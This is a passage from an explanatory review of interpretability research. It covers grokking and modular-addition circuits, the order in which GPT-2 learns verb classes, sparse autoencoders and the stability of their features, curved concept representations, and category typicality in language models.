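The measurements also capture different things. A network's activity can be neatly factored even if the calculation that produces it is fractured. The trained skull is an extreme case because its output is as symmetrical as the evolved one's, but its earlier layers are disordered. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements near the end of the network. They also found separate codes at the beginning, which makes hidden disorder less likely, but they didn't change individual weights to see whether the predictions for one process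 could change without affecting the others.

Neither side can say much yet about large models. Shai and colleagues argue that a model trained on vast amounts of text is under even more pressure to factor, because it has far more to represent than it has dimensions. This is plausible, but nobody can list the parts of human language, so nobody can work out the equivalents of 10 and 242 for a chatbot. Large datasets may also not be varied enough. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, and they give "melted apple" as an example of a rare or missing pair.

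Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models consists mostly of odd mistakes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. This might mean that the model had separate procedures for adding different things, but three attempts at each question can't rule out simpler explanations, such as sensitivity to particular words. Its successor GPT-4 answered correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can give correct answers and still be fractured inside, as the skull example shows. If so, correct answers aren't evidence against their hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

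## The order in which concepts appear during training

Researchers can also save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it trains. They compare the checkpoints' internal workings to find out whether the network stores particular examples before it learns what they have in common, or the other way round. Grokking, the delay between solving the training problems and solving new ones, is the best-known case in which a network seems to store the examples first.

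### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic problems, such as division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn only from the problems how the numbers were related, including that 5 comes after 4.

In the most extreme run, the network trained on half the table. It got almost all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving the others until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. By then it had seen each training problem roughly 100,000 times.

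The delay is long only when the data are barely sufficient. In a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the number of steps it needed to learn to solve new problems by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on old and new problems rose at almost the same time. Repeating the training examples also does not guarantee that a network will learn to solve new problems. For one complicated formula, the networks solved none in the time allowed, even after training on 95% of the table.

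### Addition on a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. A circle is useful because modular addition works like turning the hour hand of a clock. Turning the hand 9 hours from 12 and then 5 more leaves it at 2, which is 9 + 5 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer added numbers modulo 113 in much the same way. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and solved the rest after about 10,000 passes through them. Its calculation has three steps:

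1. The first layer turns the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The middle layers add the angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

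One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right one scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

The evidence for this circuit is unusually strong. Removing the five key frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A sum of five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network represents each number as a set of positions on circles. This representation is graded, yet the network uses it for every sum, including sums that were not in its training data.

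Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could measure its growth. They tracked the network's error when only the key frequencies remained and its error when those frequencies were removed. Both changed gradually well before accuracy on new problems jumped. The researchers divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training problems, then builds the circuit while the memorised answers are still in place, and finally loses the memorised answers because weight decay keeps shrinking its weights. The jump comes in this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the finding as a competition in which noise from the memorised answers masks the circuit until late in training.

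Accuracy makes the change look more abrupt than it is, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. If the right answer's score climbs steadily from 0 to 5 while a wrong answer's stays at 3, the network is wrong until the rising score passes 3 and right after that.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did need some form of regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages overfitting) to grok.

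Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports the same late jump, again with gradual hidden progress, in a learner that repeatedly re-weights its input features. It is less clear how much grokking matters outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a non-standard setup.

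### When repetition helps

Grokking suggests that repeating training examples can be useful. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), François Charton and Julia Kempe tested this on problems such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (6 for 12 and 18). They found that, for a fixed number of training steps, transformers could do better with a smaller set of repeated examples than with a larger set of examples used once.

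They also tried repeating some examples more often than others. Two groups of networks trained on the same 50 million examples. One group sampled them evenly, while the other drew a quarter of its training examples from a fixed subset of 50,000. In a billion training examples, each member of the subset appears about 5,000 times and each of the others about 15 times, compared with 20 times for every example under even sampling.

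For the same amount of training, the networks that saw a favoured subset of examples more often got more divisors right. Networks that sampled all examples evenly reached comparable results with enough training, so repetition mainly saved time here. This is consistent with the earlier finding that varied combinations help networks handle unseen ones, because both groups had the same variety available.

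A later study, *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), suggests what a network might learn in such a jump. Its network had to compute remainders of powers, such as the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. Between passes 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 together, all multiples of 23. The remainder for 46 follows from the remainder for 23 and whether the number is odd or even, so a network that can compute remainders for 23 has most of what it needs for the others. A reusable part that computes remainders for 23 would explain the joint jump, but accuracy alone can't prove that the network has one.

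An earlier checkpoint of the same network treated common and rare problems differently. When the right answer was 91, it always answered 19 on the first test sample, which repeated 512 distinct problems many times. On a wider sample without duplicates, its most common answer was 1. The researchers suspect that 1 is a fallback for problems that rarely or never appeared in the network's training.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

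In language, the order seems to be the reverse. Some theories of language learning hold that children first store what they have heard about particular words and generalise later, much as exemplar models of categorisation would suggest. Others hold that children look for general patterns from the start. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined 450 checkpoints from a 400,000-step training run of GPT-2 small, an early language model, to see which account fits it better.

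They compared 35 dative verbs, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 motion verbs, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can precede "to the", but people usually give something to a person or group and go to a place. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences. They then measured how much the averages for two verbs differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

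D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P and Q are the two sets of word probabilities, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common.

The researchers counted a rise in the average divergence between verbs of the same class as learning about individual verbs. To detect learning about classes, they used a rank test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. A verb passed if its divergences from verbs in the other class were reliably larger than its divergences from verbs in its own class.

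Differences between verb classes appeared 50 steps before differences within a class. The researchers also compared 16 verbs like "speak" and "meet" with 16 like "spray" and "load", all followed by "with the", and there both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. For the dative and motion verbs, the difference between classes peaked at around step 3,000, while verbs of the same class continued to grow apart until the end of training.

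For comparison, Jian and Manning built a learner that only counts which words occur near each verb. In this learner, individual verbs became distinct from one another before the verb classes did. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that the counting learner lacks.

In a second experiment, on grammar, the model distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that don't within the first 100 steps, the dative and motion classes after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. The order was the same in three training runs. The model typically began to learn relative clauses at step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", so whatever it learned first was narrower than a general rule for relative clauses. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order might reflect how common each construction is.

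### The same order without abstraction

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, object that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same result. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's word probabilities only from that verb's own examples, so learning about "give" changes nothing for "sell". These learners have no representation of either class.

The simulated data had two classes of 35 and 36 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb favoured 50 words, some common to all the verbs, some to its class, and some largely its own. The first learner has no noise. Its estimate moves smoothly from equal probabilities for all words towards the verb's true probabilities:

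estimate = (1 − α) × equal probabilities + α × true probabilities

where α rises from near 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. In 85% of 5,400 runs, class differences appeared first. Differences between individual verbs came first in 12%, and in the remaining 3% the tests detected neither. The exceptions came mostly from data in which the classes had little to distinguish them.

This happens because the two tests require different amounts of evidence. In the simulation, class learning begins when at least 10% of the verbs pass the rank test, which uses the order of the divergences but not their size. Learning about individual verbs begins when the average divergence within a class stays above 0.01.

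Suppose that early in training every pair of verbs from the same class has a divergence of 0.0001, and every pair from different classes has a divergence of 0.0002. The rank test already succeeds, because every divergence between classes is larger than every divergence within a class. The other test starts to detect differences only when the divergences are a hundred times as large, at about 0.01 and 0.02. Divergences grow roughly with the square of α while α is small, so this happens when α is ten times as large. Both kinds of difference have been growing together from the start, so this learner didn't learn the classes first in any meaningful sense.

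The second learner sees one word at a time and is therefore subject to chance. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as

(count of that word + k) / (n + 1,000k)

A small k makes the learner very sensitive to each observation. Suppose it has seen one word after "give" and a different one after "sell". With k = 0.01, each observed word's probability leaps from 0.001 to 0.092, and the divergence between the two verbs is 0.059, well above the threshold. With k = 1, the probability only doubles and the divergence is 0.0002. Changing k is enough to reverse the order:

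| k | Class differences first | Individual differences first | Tie | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

The early "individual differences" of a sensitive learner mostly reflect which words it happened to encounter first, so they are poor evidence that it has learned anything distinctive about a verb. When some verbs were much more common than others, as in real text, the reversal still happened, but only when k was roughly 3 to 5.

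The simulation doesn't exactly copy the original analysis. Jian and Manning state a threshold of 0.01 for dating relative clauses, but for the verb classes they say the onset is when the average divergence begins to rise. This probably makes little difference, because a rise must also reach a certain size to be visible on a graph. Houghton and Kapatsinski got the same pattern with the other thresholds they tried.

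### What survives, and what would settle it

The objection means that the order of onsets doesn't show a bias towards abstraction, but the observations still hold. GPT-2's predictions separate the verb classes within a few hundred steps, and they don't resemble those of a learner that is highly sensitive to single examples. The simulations also don't cover the relative clauses, where the same verbs appear in both categories, or the finding that different constructions emerge one after another.

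Houghton and Kapatsinski cite work by Kapatsinski suggesting that transformers weigh single observations against class averages, and they don't claim that GPT-2 memorises each verb separately. Using class averages would make transformers insensitive in the same way as a learner with a large k. It also weakens the comparison with their own simulations, because a learner that uses class averages passes information between verbs, which their memorisers never do. They reply that this pooling can result from the way a network spreads information over many units, without a separate representation of the class. They also doubt that knowledge of a verb can be separated from knowledge of its class, since part of what a learner knows about "give" is what it has in common with "sell".

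An early class difference might also arise because more of the data supports broad distinctions than narrow ones. Linear networks learn broad distinctions first for this reason, and GPT-2 might do the same. This would be a real preference for what verbs share, but it would come from the strength of the pattern rather than from a special bias.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of test for both onsets. Researchers could split each verb's sentences in half and check whether the predictions for one half of the "give" sentences resemble those for the other half more than they resemble those for "sell". This rank test for individual verbs doesn't require the differences to reach any particular size.

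New verbs would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a model reads "she glipped him the book" a few times and must then continue "she glipped the book to the". A learner that stores each verb separately would have no record of "glipped" before "to the" and could only make its default guess, while a learner with a dative class should predict a word for a person. Success would rule out the isolated memorisers in the simulations, but not exemplar models in general. The exemplar models that psychologists use compare new items with similar stored ones, and "glip" resembles "give" in its first context.

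Researchers could test whether the model shares information between verbs by training it further on "give" and checking whether its predictions for "sell" also change. They could also use half of the verbs to find a direction in the model's activity that separates dative from motion verbs, then shift the activity for the other half along it. If the model has a reusable class feature, it should begin to predict places after the shifted dative verbs, while its predictions still reflect each verb's peculiarities.

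### When the output lags behind

Both sides of this dispute date learning by the model's predictions, which can lag behind it because a language model also has to learn its readout, the step that turns its internal activity into a score for each word. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints.

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activity of the largest Pythia model studied whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Readouts from other stages of training, apart from the final one, did no better when applied to the same activity. As with the earlier classifiers, the classifier's success doesn't show that the model was using the information.

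To test whether the readout affects the timing, He and colleagues trained models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between activity and output sooner, while the models' final errors were nearly the same. They trained only one tiny model at each speed, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

This matters for the verb classes because they begin to appear very early in training. In a small Pythia model, the readout learned to group words into broad categories, such as animals, over the first 1,000 steps. An early class difference in GPT-2's predictions might therefore partly reflect the order in which its readout learned to separate words. Nobody has checked this for these verbs.

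### Following features across checkpoints

Comparing internal features avoids some of these problems, but a feature found in one checkpoint is hard to match with one found in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that fits one dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once. Researchers can then track how the contribution of a single feature grows or shrinks from one checkpoint to the next.

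They applied crosscoders to the middle layer of three open language models with about a billion weights each. To find out which features mattered for matching verbs to subjects, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb form would drop if they switched each feature off. They then worked out how that effect was divided between the checkpoints. In Pythia, these were the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion words or word pieces:

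| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Features for particular word pieces mattered most early in training, but features for grammatical groups later became more important. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can reorganise what it has learned without becoming more accurate.

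In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language. Later features more often worked in several, such as one for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The most important features of different languages overlapped most at the end of training, although the overlap dipped slightly during training for some languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of these features, and most of the ones Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets.

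The method can introduce errors. The researchers named the features by reading the text that activated them most, which is partly subjective, and early checkpoints were harder to interpret than later ones. The choice of checkpoints can also change how a feature appears to develop. In He and colleagues' study of the readout, 24% of the features in one Pythia model seemed to peak early and then fade. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

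Bayazit and colleagues describe learning that moves from the particular to the general, whereas Jian and Manning describe the opposite. The two groups studied different models and different parts of grammar, and their findings are compatible. A model with separate detectors for "-ists", "-ans" and many other plural endings would treat plural nouns alike, so its predictions could reflect a general class while its internal features were still specific to particular endings.

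## Whether language models contain discrete features

Crosscoders can follow a feature for plural nouns through training only if a language model's activity consists of separate features. Many researchers assume that it does, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, and even if it is true, the features need not be either on or off.

### Activity as a sum

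Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's activity for a text x. Each a is a fixed direction, and each z is a non-negative number that measures how strongly one feature is present. For any one text, only a few of the z values are above zero. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might have positive values for tennis, the two players, England and a decisive win, and zero for the thousands of other features, such as those for cats or algebra.

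Each a is a concept direction, and the linear networks showed how such directions arise. Under the hypothesis, each direction is also the same in every context, and the active directions add up. The directions were nearly at right angles in the small transformers that tracked five processes, but the hypothesis doesn't require this, because a language model has to represent far too many things for all their directions to be at right angles.

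### More features than dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activity lies along its direction:

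| Active features | Activity | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readings are right once the network sets the negative ones to zero. With two, the readings still identify both, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out, so the readings are the same as for an input with no active features. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

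Larger layers have room for many more features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which about 20 were active at a time. Two random directions in 100 dimensions overlap only slightly, with a typical cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1, but these overlaps add up. If 20 features are active at strength 1, the reading for any one feature is typically off by about 0.45, so reading the features one by one would make hundreds of inactive features look active. It works better to find the small set of features that together account for the whole activity.

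### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for this search. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply it to language models. It is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activity of a larger one, and it has two parts:

1. The encoder compares the activity x with a detection direction for each feature, adds an adjustable constant, and sets negative results to zero. This gives the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on.
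2. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's output direction d and adds up the results to make a reconstruction, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … (plus a constant).

Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The penalty matters because there are usually many ways to reconstruct the same activity. In the example with three directions, the activity (2, 0) is twice the first direction. It is also three times the first direction plus the second and the third. Both sums are exact, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the description with one feature. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, with k often between 32 and 128.

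The dictionary is the set of output directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model whose activity at each layer is a list of 2,304 numbers. They trained them on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Testing one feature

To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and usually have another language model describe what these have in common. That model then predicts, from the description alone, which new passages will activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

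This shows only what the feature responds to. To find out what it does, researchers change the activity inside the model and let the model continue. Subtracting z₁d₁ suppresses the first feature and leaves everything else unchanged, while adding d₁ strengthens the feature.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2024 report *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude described itself as the bridge.

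The result shows that the direction affects what the model writes about and isn't tied to particular words. But the direction was set to ten times its normal maximum, so the experiment reveals little about how the model uses it in ordinary text. The experiment also doesn't show that "Golden Gate Bridge" is a basic unit. Peng and colleagues recount that the features with the most similar directions stood for nearby places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and that a smaller dictionary had a broader San Francisco feature instead.

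### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a model is built from a fixed set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one and counted a feature as shared if its detection and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

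Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while dictionaries of 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a sensible description does not guarantee that another run would find the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model uses.

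The size of the problem depends on the method. Dictionaries trained with the penalty overlapped more than those that kept the k largest strengths. Smaller dictionaries and longer training also increased the overlap. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of the features strictly matched features in the larger run, and after 50 million, 29% did. The reconstructions were already close to their final quality after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled.

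Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are correct. Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features in their artificial data. When some of these features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in activity. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can even reach practically zero error on such data without recovering any true feature.

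A later study suggests that features that change between runs matter less than those that reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more often and phrases less often. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

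The unstable features also tended to lie in the same part of the activity space in every run, although their directions differed. Different sets of directions may describe that region equally well, just as two grids turned at different angles can map the same field. If so, the model does represent something in that region, but no single direction is the real feature.

### Broad features that disappear

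Enlarging a dictionary can replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for words that start with "a", while a larger one has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". In a related fault, called absorption, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with "l" might not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word already covers it.

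Both follow from the preference for few active features. Suppose that the model has a direction for pets and smaller additional ones for dogs and cats. A dictionary that matches these directions needs two active features for every text about a dog. A dictionary with one feature for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat" needs only one, and it reconstructs the model's activity equally well. But it has no feature for pets in general, even though both of its features include the pet direction.

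Peng and colleagues followed the letter "a" through dictionaries of different sizes. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the best feature for "a":

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad feature broke up as the dictionaries grew, then came back in the largest ones. Size may not be the main reason, because the researchers also let the largest dictionaries use 128 features per text and the smaller ones only 32. When they raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the broad feature no longer disappeared at the middle sizes. Splitting may therefore depend more on how strictly a researcher limits the number of active features than on the model's concepts.

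### Scores that untrained networks also reach

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many cases, especially for the larger models, the features of the random networks had interpretability scores close to those of the trained ones.

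This may happen because random layers largely preserve the structure of text, which already consists of separate words, most of them absent from any given passage. When the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the score than on the features.

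Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each output direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single features that match known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on editing particular facts (0.73 against 0.72).

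The cosine limit is looser than it seems, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active. But another version that fixed the output directions completely also remained competitive. At the least, an autoencoder can pass the standard tests with directions that are far from any the model uses.

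### Days on a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the activity of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as they worked on problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Months formed a circle too. The arrangement suits the task because moving two days ahead means turning two sevenths of the way around the circle, much as the small transformers did in modular addition. GPT-2 also had circles but got almost none of the problems right, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it to solve them.

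Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and curved surfaces for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of features whose strengths together give the position along it. It could also use many features, each active on one stretch of the curve. The researchers found that trained autoencoders use an untidy mixture of the two. The many ways to divide a curve into stretches could also explain why different training runs find different features.

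To check whether the curves matter, they gradually moved the model's activity from its average for one value, such as Wednesday, to its average for another, such as Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the positions affect the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses the values in between, because a language model converts scores into probabilities with a smooth function. If Thursday's score relative to Wednesday's rises steadily from −4 to 4, Thursday's share of the probability between them goes through 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, even if the model never represents anything between the two days. Values between two temperatures do have a meaning, unlike values between two weekdays.

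*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this problem for weekdays. In ordinary text, some points seem to fall between two days on the ring, but this may be because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. To test this, the researchers ended the same passage with each weekday in turn and subtracted the average of the seven results. The title suggests that they favour spokes over a ring.

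A circle of weekdays could also come from seven separate, overlapping features rather than one circular variable. Suppose each day has its own feature, the features' directions are all at right angles, and each day activates its own feature at strength 1 and those of its two neighbours at 0.5. The cosine similarity is then 0.67 between adjacent days, 0.17 between days two apart, and 0 between days three apart. The days form a ring, although no single feature is circular. Peng and colleagues make the general point that features which tend to be active together can produce a curve even if their directions are unrelated.

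### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues also reply to the other objections by asking what researchers should find if the linear representation hypothesis were exactly true. They first prove that the true features, which they call atomic, would be the only efficient description. Any dictionary that described the activity equally well with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many active features for some texts.

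They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes that word plus a second one to cancel the pavement. The proof assumes that the features occur in every combination, but in language they don't.

The second result is that, under somewhat weaker assumptions, a well-trained dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature recovers the most common ones. A feature is sure to be recovered if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all those that don't fit. Larger dictionaries keep these features and add rarer ones. If the nth most common feature is 1/n² as frequent as the most common one, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed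 only 10 times as many. In simulations, the researchers recovered a much larger share than is guaranteed.

They tested this on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

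When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of their features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was never above 15% and was usually close to zero. One of the five collections contained all the data, so the higher figures may be partly due to shared texts.

The 70% here and Paulo and Belrose's 30% are less contradictory than they look. Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small dictionary in larger ones, and a small dictionary holds mostly common features. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, which also contain many rare ones. A model could easily have common features that every run finds and many rare ones that each run divides up differently. This also fits the results on artificial data, where the autoencoders recovered mainly the most common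 features.

The tests are seriously limited because they used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly so that search engines can find similar texts, and don't write anything. A chatbot's internal activity changes with every word and also has to carry the information the model needs to choose the next one. Peng and colleagues say the natural next step is to test the internal activity of ordinary language models.

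Features might also persist because of the texts rather than the models. If common topics produce common patterns, any method that looks for sparse patterns may find them repeatedly, and Heap and colleagues showed how much of this structure survives in a random network. Comparing the persistence of features in trained and untrained embedding models would help settle this. The two models agreed only partly. Their largest dictionaries had about 11,000 features (8% of the total) with closely matching activity, although a looser standard raised this to 27,000.

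### Directions and switches

Even if the atomic theory were completely correct, that wouldn't make the features discrete in the everyday sense, because each z in the equation can be any number from zero upwards. For example, a direction for "formal language" could exist and affect what the model writes while formality varied continuously from one text to the next.

Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini dictionary has a feature for the *Transformers* films and toys. In their examples, it is off for most texts but varies in strength when it is on. Its strength was 0.27 for a question about whom Optimus Prime fights, 0.24 for one about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, 0.21 for a sentence about the actors who voice Optimus Prime and Megatron, and 0.04 for one about electrical transformers. It was zero for the other texts they list, on subjects such as Photoshop and Kafka.

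However, the zeros may come from the autoencoder. Suppose a model's activity along the "formal" direction is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across texts. If the encoder subtracts 6 and sets negative results to zero, the feature is off for more than half of all texts and ranges from 0 to 4 in the rest. Someone looking only at the dictionary would see a feature that switches on, even though the model's activity varies continuously. Keeping only the k largest strengths has a similar effect, because a weak feature drops to zero whenever k others are stronger.

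A better test would measure the model's own activity along the direction, before any threshold is applied. If the feature is all-or-none, the values for different texts should fall into two clusters with little in between. Researchers could also raise the activity in small steps and look for a jump in later layers, before the model converts its scores into smooth probabilities. A feature could show two clusters but no jump, for instance if the topic is either present or absent in nearly every text but later layers respond gradually to the activity.

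### Robins, penguins and word vectors

People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s experiments. They studied more than 40 models whose internal activity researchers can inspect, which excluded closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

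They sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors, which represent each word without context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size had little effect. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, and even simple word vectors that predate modern chatbots scored close to the best recent models.

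The models captured typicality less well. The researchers ranked items by how close their vectors were to their category's vector, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. BERT reached 0.38, but most models were below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at ranking the members within them.

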